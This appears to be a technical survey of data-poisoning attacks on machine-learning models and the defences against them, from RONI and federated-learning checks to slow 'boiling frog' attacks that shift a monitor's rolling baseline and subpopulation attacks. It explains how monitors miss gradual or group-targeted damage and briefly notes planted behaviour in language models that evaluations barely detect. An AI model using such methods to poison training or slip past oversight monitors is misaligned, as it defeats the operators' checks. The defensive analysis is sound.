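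Models that learn continuously have no separate releases to check, and testing them after every example would take a lot of computation. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) suggest measuring accuracy on validation data only when the number of training examples with unusually high *loss* passes a limit. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. In their test on handwritten digits, every poisoned example had a higher loss than any normal one.

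An attacker can benefit even when the check works. If every update contains poison and the operator rejects them all, the current filter stays free of poison but becomes outdated as spam changes. The operator therefore needs to find the harmful messages and retrain without them.

### Testing messages one at a time

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures how much harm each message does when a filter learns from it:

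1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail already collected.
2. Train a filter on the 20 messages and count its mistakes on the validation messages.
3. Add the message in question to the 20, train again, and count again.
4. Repeat with fresh draws until there are five results, and average the change.
5. Exclude the message from the real training set if the average harm is too large.

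The harm is visible because the training set has only 21 messages, so a single message makes up almost 5% of it. One message among 10,000 would have too little effect to measure.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack, the attack that made SpamBayes useless with 1% of its training mail. RONI identified every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the small filter delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so any limit between 4.4 and 6.8 separated the two groups.

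The result is strong, but the experiment was small, and the researchers called it preliminary. Even with no false positives among 120 messages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.5%. They also tested only spam as the added message, so they did not measure how often RONI would exclude useful legitimate mail.

Later work found RONI less dependable in other settings. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) applied it to models that predict quantities, again with 50 validation examples and five trials. The models' average squared error under attack was 18.11% higher with RONI than with no defence, possibly because the validation examples could themselves include poison. The amount of computation is another obstacle. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) notes that the number of models to train grows in proportion to the size of the training set. For 10,000 messages, five trials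 with two trainings each would mean up to 100,000 small trainings, which is feasible for a filter that counts words but not for a large neural network.

RONI also judges each message alone, so it can miss harm that builds up over many individually mild ones.

### The message that had not yet arrived

RONI failed completely against the focused attack, which tries to block one expected message, such as a rival's bid. The focused attack works like the dictionary attack, except that the attacker fills the spam with words likely to appear in the target message. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 target messages, with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets.

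RONI could not distinguish these attack messages from ordinary spam. Its validation messages came from mail that had already arrived, but the attack affected a bid that had not yet arrived. Most of the old mail shared few of the bid's distinctive words, so the filter still classified that mail correctly.

A rough calculation shows that a larger sample of old mail would help little. If one legitimate message in 1,000 resembled the bid, five validation sets with 25 legitimate messages each would have only a 12% chance of including one. Even if they included one and the filter blocked it, average harm would rise by only 0.2 messages, far below the 4.4 that ordinary spam can cause. A release check on overall accuracy has the same weakness.

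A variant called tRONI measures only the effect on the target. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* points out that this assumes the defender knows which cases the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A defender can sometimes guess these cases. For example, Nelson and colleagues observe that bids may follow a common template, which makes the attack easier. A company could use the same template to write realistic sample bids and reject any filter that blocks one.

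### Updates from many clients

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send the result to a central server. The server combines these models into a new shared model and returns it to the clients for another round. The server never receives the training data, so it can't check it for poisoned examples, but it can test each client's model before combining the models.

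Testing only the combined model may not reveal the attacker. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated three clients that jointly trained an intrusion detector. When one client reversed 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the combined model stayed at 99.96%. The combined model took a majority vote, and the two honest clients supplied two thirds of the votes. When the attacker reversed only 20% of its labels, its model was still 99.82% accurate, so even testing that model separately would have given a server little sign of the attack.

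Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared each client's accuracy with the average of all clients. Their detector flagged any client that fell too far below the average, using a threshold that changed from round to round. A second version also compared accuracy on each class. Ten clients, two of them poisoned, trained on CIFAR-10 for 16 rounds, so the detector had 32 chances to flag a poisoned client and 128 to flag an honest one by mistake.

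| Poisoning | Fall in the shared model's accuracy, points | Poisoned clients flagged, of 32 | Honest clients flagged, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 1.4 | 16 | 3 |
| One class relabelled as another | 0.06 | 14 | 1 |
| One class given random labels (second version) | 2.1 | 22 | 3 |
| Altered pixels | 0.9 | 16 | 3 |
| "Lazy" client (second version) | 1.01 | 6 | 3 |

A "lazy" client returns the shared model unchanged, so it contributes nothing. The detector found few such cases, probably because the returned model is as accurate as the last shared one.

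Missing half the cases in a round matters less if the server keeps a record of earlier rounds. Valadi and colleagues suggest disconnecting a client after three flags in ten rounds. If rounds were independent, this rule would remove 95% of clients with random labels within ten rounds, 28% of lazy clients, and about 0.1% of honest clients. Real rounds are unlikely to be independent, because a client that escapes detection once may well escape again with the same data.

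A detector that compares clients with their average also works less well when there are more attackers, because they pull the average down. More recent methods rely on trusted data held by the server. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), the server tests each model on 200 clean examples and rejects it if its loss exceeds a fixed limit. When half of 100 clients used wrong labels, this method reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 80.7% on pictures of clothing, compared with 43.5% and 35.4% for plain averaging.

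The limit in that experiment was very lenient, however. It allowed a loss of 2.5, while a model that gave each of the ten classes a 10% probability would have a loss of 2.3. The server would accept such a model even though it had learned nothing. The method worked because the models trained on mislabelled data gave high probabilities to the wrong classes. The researchers tested no other attack. Their system also pays clients for accepted models, which deters an attacker who wants the payment but not one who wants to cause damage.

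*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed limit. The server starts with the client model that has the lowest loss on trusted data, then averages in the next best for as long as each addition lowers the loss. The combined model is at least as good on the trusted data as the best single client's model, so one honest client can be enough. In tests with up to 80% malicious clients, the method beat standard alternatives in most attack scenarios.

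*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that splits clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and uses only the low-loss group. This would normally exclude some clients even when all of them are honest, most likely those whose data differ from the server's, such as a hospital with unusual patients.

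The server can also compare the direction of each update with that of an update it calculates from trusted data. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) did this with 1,000 clean drawings. The share of drawings that a label-flipping attack pushed into the wrong class fell from 12.6% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method gave no protection when every client was malicious.

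All these defences need the server to hold representative data, but organisations often choose federated learning to avoid collecting data centrally. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) calls this requirement a strong assumption that may conflict with privacy. *FedFG* (2026) tests client models on synthetic examples instead, but its generator combines contributions from the clients, so an attacker might also be able to influence the test.

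### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

Training programs often save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data. Developers commonly keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation data. They do this to avoid overtraining, but it can also undo part of an attack they don't know about.

In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on clean images throughout 100 passes through the training data. With one poison, the network reached 57.3% accuracy after eight passes but finished at 8.15%. The same kind of network reaches about 95% when trained on clean data, so picking the best checkpoint would have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. That checkpoint would still be far worse than a sound model already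 in service, so a release check should reject it.

With other poisons, no checkpoint was good. For one kind of unlearnable example, the best accuracy was 33.8% and the final accuracy was 32.8%. Networks that learned the poison sooner generally had lower peak accuracy, presumably because they had less time to learn from the pictures' real content. With nearly 85% of the poisons, training loss became low within ten passes through the data. A trigger that counts high-loss examples, like the one Yang and colleagues proposed, would therefore probably miss many of these poisons.

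The peak accuracies are slightly too high, because the researchers picked them using the same test images they used to report accuracy. A more serious problem arises if the validation images come from the poisoned collection and contain the planted patterns, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on those images could then favour the most damaged model.

### A clean, current and large enough test set

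To keep a test set clean, its labels must be protected from attackers and its examples must stay out of the training data. Examples can end up in both sets by accident. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that 3,990 of the 5,000 images in one of their evaluation sets had been used to train the original model, because they had split the same data twice with different random settings. They could still use the set to rank their later models against one another, but not to measure how well any of them handled new drawings.

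A clean test set also goes out of date. If spammers begin to use reputable sending addresses, a filter that correctly learns to trust those addresses less might do worse on older mail, and an old test set could lead the operator to reject the right update. Staff can keep the set current by regularly adding a random sample of new messages they have labelled themselves, with a limit on messages per sender so that one campaign can't fill it.

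The number of trusted messages needed depends on the smallest loss the defender wants to detect. If exactly one of the two filters is right on 2% of messages, detecting a half-point loss takes about 6,900 trusted messages, compared with 850 for the two-point loss above. The SpamBayes experiments trained on only 10,000 messages. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that a defender who can collect that much trusted data could train on it alone.

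## Does monitoring catch an attack that proceeds slowly?

A monitor can miss a slow attack completely if its reference value falls along with the model's performance. Suppose a spam filter starts at 95% accuracy. Its operator retrains it every week, and poisoned messages lower its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points each time. The monitor raises an alarm when accuracy is two points below the reference. The table compares a rolling reference (the average accuracy over the previous four weeks) with a fixed one (the original 95%).

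| Week | Accuracy | Average of previous four weeks | Gap from rolling average | Gap from fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 94.2% | 94.7% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 93.0% | 93.5% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 26 | 89.8% | 90.3% | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 52 | 84.6% | 85.1% | 0.5 | 10.4 |

The monitor that uses the fixed reference raises an alarm in week 10. The one that uses the rolling average raises no alarm, even though the filter loses more than ten points in a year, because the gap from that average never exceeds 0.5 points.

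If accuracy falls by r points a week and is compared with its average over the previous w weeks, the gap between the two settles at r(w + 1)/2 points. With a four-week average and a two-point alarm threshold, a steady decline of less than 0.8 points a week never triggers the alarm, though it could add up to about 40 points in a year. A longer average can detect slower declines. With a 26-week average, a decline of 0.2 points a week from a previously stable level would trigger the alarm in week 13.

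These figures leave out random variation. With 1,400 labelled messages a week, it would push the gap from the four-week average past the two-point limit two or three times during the year. The next reading would usually be back under the limit, so the operator might well dismiss these as false alarms. With the fixed reference, random variation would typically trigger the alarm a week or two earlier, and later readings would confirm it.

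A release check that compares each new filter with the one in service has the same weakness, because each release becomes the reference for the next. If one filter is right and the other wrong on 2% of messages, the operator would need about 43,000 trusted messages to detect a loss of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. Comparing the new filter with the version from ten weeks earlier would take far fewer messages, because the loss would have grown to two points.

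### What a fixed reference costs

A fixed reference is valid only if a sound filter would score the same today as when the operator set the reference. Suppose spammers get better at disguising their messages, and the accuracy of a sound filter falls steadily by three points over a year. The gap passes the two-point alarm threshold after about 35 weeks, and from then on nearly every reading raises an alarm although nobody has attacked the filter. The operator will probably reset the reference to the current level, and each reset lets an attacker lower accuracy by up to another two points without raising an alarm.

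The monitor can also miss an attack. If mail became easier to sort and a filter that wasn't under attack could reach 97% accuracy, an attack could lower accuracy by four points, to 93%, before the alarm went off.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measured this trade-off in a related task, detecting groups of accounts that work together to copy a model by querying it. With a rolling reference, the detector caught a slowly growing campaign 12% of the time, but caught the same campaign 95% of the time when it started abruptly. A frozen reference raised detection of the slow campaign to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms, but sharply reduced detection in later weeks.

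Short rolling histories are especially easy to shift. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance against an idealised attacker who advanced in small steps. The attacker caused false alarms in 63.8% of healthy cases with a history length of 30, 84.8% with a length of 10, and 86.8% with a length of 5. The proposed fix is to compare new data with the last state a person verified.

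For a spam filter, staff would reset the reference performance level only after labelling a fresh random sample of mail and testing the filter on it. They could also run an archived filter on the same sample. New kinds of spam should hurt the archived filter at least as much as the retrained one, so if the retrained filter does worse, a change in the mail is unlikely to be the reason. This comparison would still miss an attack that harmed the retrained filter no more than becoming outdated had harmed the archived one.

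An operator can also use a rolling reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes, but using both produces more false alarms.

### The Boiling Frog study

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known experiment on slow poisoning, which tested a detector of unusual network traffic. The experiment used records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. Each week the detector learned a few broad patterns from traffic measured every five minutes, then flagged any traffic in the following week that didn't fit them. The attacker controlled one node and wanted to flood part of the network without setting off the detector.

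The detector missed 4% of floods when its training data were clean, and 24% when the attacker had increased traffic on the relevant links by an average of 10% during the preceding week. In a slower version, called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the volume by only 5% each week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, another report on the attacks, found that the slow strategy needed much less added traffic and took only moderately longer.

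This was an integrity attack, but a monitor's baseline can shift in the same way. Weekly retraining changed what the detector treated as normal traffic, just as each week of poor results lowers a baseline computed as a rolling average.

Researchers later looked for detectors that are harder to shift. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes one by Rubinstein and others, called "antidote", and reports that poisoning had little effect on it. Antidote uses robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

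*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studied a detector that flags points too far from the average of its training data. If an attacker controls all the new data and the detector keeps only a limited history, the attacker can move the average by about the same distance with each step, like the reference in the first example. Tests on real network traffic confirmed this steady progress. To hide an attack, the attacker had to replace between 0% and 35% of the initial number of training points. According to the survey, such poisoning becomes arbitrarily difficult if the operator properly uses external constraints. For a spam filter, Bursztein's recommended limit on each user's training examples might be such a constraint.

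### Industrial detectors that seemed to resist

Two studies of industrial control systems reached nearly opposite conclusions about slow poisoning. Both examined detectors that use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them. The detector raises an alert if the reconstruction differs too much from the actual readings. The operator regularly retrains it on new readings and leaves out any that caused an alert, so an attacker has to poison it in small steps. The poisoning was again an integrity attack, meant to hide a later attack on the plant.

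Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to hide ten attacks recorded at an experimental water-treatment plant. They could hide none of them at full strength, and only weakened versions of four. Adding two related sensors to the detection model defeated three of these, and halving the alert threshold defeated the fourth. They suggested that such detectors are hard to manipulate because physical processes tie sensor readings closely together.

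Two years later, a study with the same lead author largely reversed this result. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) retested seven of the ten attacks in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, using detectors that examined 2 to 30 consecutive readings at a time. They hid six of the attacks at every length, and the seventh only at the shortest.

They also succeeded with all four attacks on a simulated chemical plant. Without poisoning, these attacks set off between 73 and 349 alerts. With poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off 71, too late to give useful warning before the plant shut down.

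Different test data may explain part of the reversal. The 2020 study started from readings recorded during the attacks, with no record of what the sensors would otherwise have shown. The 2022 study applied the same changes to normal records. Its result deserves more weight because it covered more systems and included a simulated plant that reacts to the false readings.

Kravchik and colleagues also found several changes that made poisoning harder:

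- **A lower alert threshold.** Attackers needed more poisoned data, and below some thresholds they failed. With the usual detection method, the threshold for the water plant could be as low as 0.05, a quarter of the default, without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences of readings.** These also increased the amount of poison needed in most tests. The detector's F1 on the water-plant attacks fell slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with 10 to 40.
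- **A different type of network.** Poison designed for the autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network in all 70 tests, although it did make the attack look less unusual.
- **Two detectors at once.** On artificial signals, the attacker needed 5 poisoned samples to defeat a detector of short sequences and 3 to defeat a detector of longer ones, but 12 to defeat both together. For a larger attack the numbers were 8, 5 and 62.

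Using both detectors delayed the attack but did not stop it. On artificial signals, the researchers could make a detector accept almost any attack given unlimited time. But they point out that ordinary changes in a real plant would make older poisoned data ineffective, and that a long campaign gives human operators more chances to notice it. Going more slowly therefore doesn't always help the attacker.

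### Changes that escape the detector

Some gradual changes escape detection because of how the detector summarises the data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can change in ways that commonly used drift detectors never detect.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) describes simulated robots whose monitors use a *world model*, which predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. The monitors checked for growing prediction errors but missed disturbances that swung evenly around zero. A CUSUM had a false positive rate above 95% even without drift. It is designed for steady random noise, but the world model's errors varied over time, so a fixed reference was of little use.

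*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that a CUSUM screen caught 40% of aggressive poisoning of a world model at a 6% false alarm rate, but only 8% of a stealthier version.

### A quiet period before a collapse

Slow poisoning can also do most of its damage in a single update. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied models that keep learning from new data, using a ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-10 photographs. A plain poisoning attack lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07% in one update. In the accumulative version, accuracy was still 82.09% after 1,000 poisoned updates, but one more update lowered it to 27.66%.

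Performance did fall slightly during the quiet period, by 1.3 points. An operator with a fixed reference would need about 7,300 labelled images to detect a loss of that size reliably, and the performance of a model that is still learning can vary by that much without an attack. An operator with a rolling reference would be even less likely to detect the loss.

The experiment simulated federated learning and gave the attacker the unusual power to see the model's internal state and alter the updates that clients sent to the server. When the attacker could alter only the training images, the final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points. Accuracy in those tests had usually fallen by two to five points before that update, so an alarm set two points below a fixed reference would often have sounded in time.

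Limiting the size of each update also reduced the damage. The fall to 27.66% occurred with a fairly loose limit. With a limit ten times stricter, accuracy after the final update was 69.54%, and with one a hundred times stricter it was 80.98%. But strict limits also slow down learning from good data.

### Comparing a model with an older copy

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that looks for suspicious training examples instead of waiting for accuracy to fall. It compares the current model with a fixed reference, a copy saved much earlier.

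The defence measures how much the two models' probabilities for the possible labels of a new image differ, and the researchers call the result the *Memorization Discrepancy*. They mostly use a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the old model gives label i the probability p<sub>i</sub> and the current model gives it q<sub>i</sub>, the discrepancy is

D = Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>).

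Suppose an image has two possible labels, and the current model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the old model gives them 80% and 20%, the discrepancy D is 0.04. If the old model gives them 30% and 70%, D is 1.03. Poisoned images tend to have a higher D than clean ones because the attacker designs them for the current model, and they affect the old one differently.

The defence then works in four steps:

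1. Save a copy of the model during training on trusted data.
2. Calculate D for each new image, using the saved copy and the current model.
3. If D exceeds a threshold, adjust the image slightly so that it fits its label better. Repeat until D falls below the threshold or the number of adjustments reaches a limit.
4. Train the current model on the resulting images.

Zhu and colleagues started the threshold for CIFAR-10 at 0.5 and raised it by 0.02 with each batch, because the discrepancy of clean images also grows as the model learns. They estimated both numbers from clean data.

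They tested the defence on a ResNet-18 that had reached 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of results show accuracy during an accumulative attack, and the last shows accuracy after 100 batches of clean data.

| Defence | After the poisoned batches | After the final batch | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Limit on the size of updates | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
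| Adjust every image | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Adjust only images above the threshold | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The new defence and the two older ones all prevented most of the damage. The new defence outperformed limiting updates by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes). But it took about 13 times as long per batch on CIFAR-10 and gave lower accuracy on clean data. An operator who considers an attack unlikely could reasonably prefer the simpler limit. The new defence's main advantage over adjusting every image is that it does much less harm when there is no attack.

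The discrepancy would make a poor alarm by itself. In a test with only clean images, 28% of those from CIFAR-10 exceeded the threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer clean images but misses more poisoned ones. Moving from a low setting to a high one raised the model's accuracy from 80.8% to 87.1%, but it also raised the share of poisoned examples that escaped correction from 12.5% to 87.5%.

The age of the saved copy matters as much as the age of a monitor's reference value. The model had made 40 passes through its training data before the attack. With a copy from the 20th pass, accuracy after the final batch was 77.3%, but with one from the 30th pass and the same threshold, it was only 63.6%. Adjusting the threshold for the newer copy raised accuracy to 76.8%. In VGG-11, a different kind of network, poisoned images had a lower average discrepancy than clean ones in five of six comparisons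 with copies up to 24 passes old. Their average was clearly higher only with copies at least 28 passes old.

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the measure and tried to keep the discrepancy low. The harder they tried, the less damage they did. On an undefended model, the fall caused by the final batch shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. In a preliminary test of federated learning, the server used the discrepancy to decide which updates to limit. After 500 poisoned steps, accuracy was 79.84%, compared with 78.95% when the server limited all updates and 69.23% with no defence.

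The method has only been developed for models that learn from a stream of data, and the operator has to choose the threshold carefully. Even with the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.1 points before the final batch, compared with 10.6 points without it. An ordinary monitor with a fixed reference could have detected either loss and halted training.

### Stopping the final update and repairing the model

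A monitor on the live model would detect a fall in accuracy to 27.66% almost immediately, but by then users would already be getting wrong answers. Testing a separate copy of the model before release could prevent this. Twenty trusted images would be enough to reveal such a large fall. Even testing 100 images after every training batch of 100 would increase the computation needed for training by perhaps a third, because classifying an image takes much less computation than learning from it.

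The operator would have to test every update. Yang and colleagues' less demanding method, which responds only to unusually high losses, would probably not have helped in the test by Pang and colleagues, because the final batch was clean and the model still classified most ordinary images correctly when that batch arrived.

To repair the model, the operator has to return to a version from before the poisoning began, in this case 1,000 updates earlier, and retrain it without the suspect data. Blocking or rolling back the final update is not enough, because the poisoned updates have already made the previous version fragile, even though its accuracy of 82.09% looks healthy. That version would collapse again if it learned from the same batch, and possibly from other ordinary data. Removing the final batch from the training data would also leave the model fragile.

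To find a sound version, the operator could train copies of earlier versions on the rejected batch and see which ones collapse. But a version that survives may still contain poison. In one series of tests, accuracy after a clean final batch was still 84.12% following 50 poisoned updates, compared with 63.02% following 200 and 41.71% following 500. It would therefore be safer to restore a version much older than the most recent one that survives.

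A spam filter that loses 0.2 points a week will have lost two points when the alarm sounds in week 10. Restoring the version from week 9 would recover only 0.2 of those points. The last undamaged version is ten weeks old by then, so an operator who keeps only the four most recent versions no longer has it.

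## Does monitoring catch an attack on a small group or a hidden trigger?

An operator who monitors only overall accuracy will usually miss an attack that ruins a system for one user in a hundred, although a few labelled cases from the affected group would reveal it. Suppose 1% of a filter's mail is in Portuguese, and a poisoned update lowers accuracy on that mail from 95% to 45%, while accuracy on all other mail stays at 95%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 50, or half a percentage point. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the operator would need about 17,000 labelled messages to detect that change reliably.

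If the operator measured mistakes on Portuguese mail separately, a dozen labelled messages would be enough to detect the damage. An alarm at three or more mistakes would catch it 99% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. To get a dozen Portuguese messages from a random sample of all mail, the operator would have to label about 1,200 messages, which is still only a fourteenth of 17,000.

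| Group's share of traffic | Fall in overall accuracy | Labels needed, overall accuracy | Labels needed to find a dozen group members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 221 | 120 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 16,941 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 1.6 million | 12,000 |

If the attacked group is ten times smaller, the operator must label ten times as many randomly chosen examples to find the same number of its members, and roughly a hundred times as many to detect the harm in average performance.

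### Attacks on subpopulations

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave this kind of attack its name and a definition. A subpopulation is a set of inputs that resemble one another by some measure of distance. The attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible inside it and as few as possible outside. The *target damage* T is the rise in the error rate within the group, and the *collateral damage* C is the rise for everyone else. If the group makes up a share s of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by

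s × T + (1 − s) × C.

An attack on a group is an ordinary availability attack if the group is the whole population, and a targeted attack if the group is a single input, such as the rival's bid in the focused attack on SpamBayes.

The team tested four collections: CIFAR-10, photographs of faces (UTKFace), film reviews (IMDB), and census records used to predict income (UCI Adult). A program formed most of the groups by sorting each collection into 100 clusters. The simulated attacker had similar data but never saw the training examples or the finished model. It added 0.5, 1 or 2 wrongly labelled examples for every training example in the group. The table shows the results for a ratio of 1, using the larger model where the team tested two. The last column applies the formula above to a group of 1%.

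| Collection | Accuracy before | Target damage, five worst-hit groups (points) | Collateral damage (points) | Overall loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| UTKFace | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| IMDB | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Most of the overall loss comes from the collateral damage. On CIFAR-10, the targeted group accounts for 0.6 points and everyone else for 1.3. A release check with a few thousand trusted examples might well detect the total loss of 1.9 points, but the operator could not tell from the overall figure which group had lost 60 points.

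These attacks needed little poison. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, 126 examples in a training set of 25,000 raised one group's error rate by 74 points. The averages overstate the typical danger because the researchers picked the five worst-hit groups after measuring the damage. An attacker who didn't know the type of network did much less harm to CIFAR-10 groups, usually 15 or 16 points.

Some groups were demographic, such as Black women in the census data whose education ended with high school. Accuracy for this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many examples as the group had.

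Jagielski and colleagues then tried several existing defences, which search the training data for suspicious examples and remove them. One, called TRIM, repeatedly discards the examples that the model fits worst. The researchers even gave it the exact number of poisoned examples. TRIM eliminated the 48-point damage to the worst-hit group of faces, but increased the damage to another group from 24 points to 26. It can increase the damage when poisoned examples outnumber genuine ones within a group, because the model then fits the genuine ones worst and TRIM discards them.

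Two defences designed for backdoors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, did no better. Activation clustering looks for odd clusters in a network's internal signals. It found every poisoned face but discarded 25.7% of the training set along with them, and the damage fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8. With spectral signatures, the damage rose to 29.0 points.

### A limit on automatic defences

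The same study includes a theorem stating that no automatic defence can protect certain learning programs from this attack. The theorem assumes that:

- the training set has n examples from k groups that don't overlap, and the program knows which group each example belongs to;
- there are two possible labels;
- the program gives a whole group one label, chosen only from the training labels within that group so as to minimise mistakes.

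Under these assumptions, some attack with at most n/k added examples makes the program more likely than not to change its original answer. The attacker picks the smallest group, which can't have more than n/k members, and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. The data then support both labels equally, and the program cannot distinguish the genuine half from the added half. If the smallest group is expected to supply a share α of the data, fewer than about 2αn added examples are nearly always enough. For 1,000 examples and an expected share of 1%, 20 added examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

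The theorem assumes that each group's label is decided in isolation, which isn't how real models work. In the experiments, no group fell to 0% accuracy even when poisoned examples outnumbered genuine ones two to one. The theorem also covers only defences without human input. If a trusted person checked the labels of a few group members, those labels would show which examples to believe, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set for this purpose. Monitoring is therefore still possible, because an operator with trusted labels from the group can measure the damage whether or not any program could have prevented it.

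### Which groups and which models are most vulnerable

A defender with few labels would like to know which groups to watch. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for signs that a group is easy to attack in linear models, which classify by a weighted sum. They attacked 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in the census data, and counted how many poisoned examples it took to make the model misclassify half of each group. For the four groups they illustrate from one artificial data set with well-separated classes, that number ranged from 5% to 36% of the size of the training set.

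The amount of poison the attack would need could be predicted by comparing how well two models fit the clean training data: the unpoisoned model, and the best-fitting model that gets at least half the group wrong. If the second fits almost as well as the first, the group is easy to attack, because the model can fail on it without getting much else wrong. Neither the group's size nor the model's original accuracy on it predicted the amount of poison. Attacks on the easiest groups should also cause the least collateral damage, which makes them harder to detect from overall accuracy.

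*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 poisoning experiments on neural networks and simpler models, using census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. The damage depended on the size of both the target group and the model. In the strongest attack on the comments, two thirds of the target group's training labels were wrong. The smallest groups lost only about 4 points of accuracy on average, while large groups lost a lot of accuracy in every model. Model size mattered most for groups in between. One group of 314 comments lost 2 points in the smallest language model and 82 in a larger one.

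At that attack strength, the largest models suffered 89% more target damage than the smallest on the census data, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to larger models' greater capacity to memorise unusual cases. The two studies don't strictly conflict over group size, since they used different models and measured vulnerability differently. But an operator can't safely assume that small groups are either immune or especially exposed.

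The trend with model size does not hold everywhere either. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned the behaviour of language models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a single task, and found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability. The planted behaviour appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown almost no sign of it.

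### Measuring slices separately

The natural response is to compute metrics for each slice of traffic as well as the whole. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, lists this among the standard detection techniques.

Measuring each group separately also helps explain a fall in the average. In one simulation in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, the CUSUM raised an alarm after the researchers increased the share of patients from groups that the model already served poorly, even though the model had not changed. Separate charts for each group would have stayed level, whereas a subpopulation attack would have made the targeted group's chart drop.

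However, the operator has to choose the slices, and can only use categories that the system records. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that the right categories may be missing from the data. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) demonstrates this risk. The researchers added two kinds of artefact to images, one known to the analyst and one unknown. Comparing images with and without the known artefact revealed a performance gap but missed a much larger gap caused by the unknown one.

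A program that searched for clusters of similar images did find the hidden groups, without being told about either artefact. This kind of search is well suited to detecting the attack, because Jagielski and colleagues did more damage to groups found by clustering than to groups defined by recorded attributes (33.5 points against 19.2 on faces, for the five worst-hit groups at the highest poisoning rate). A defender can cluster trusted examples in much the same way, though the clusters may not match the attacker's. The defender should confirm any suspicious cluster on fresh labels, because a search through many clusters will turn up some that look bad by chance.

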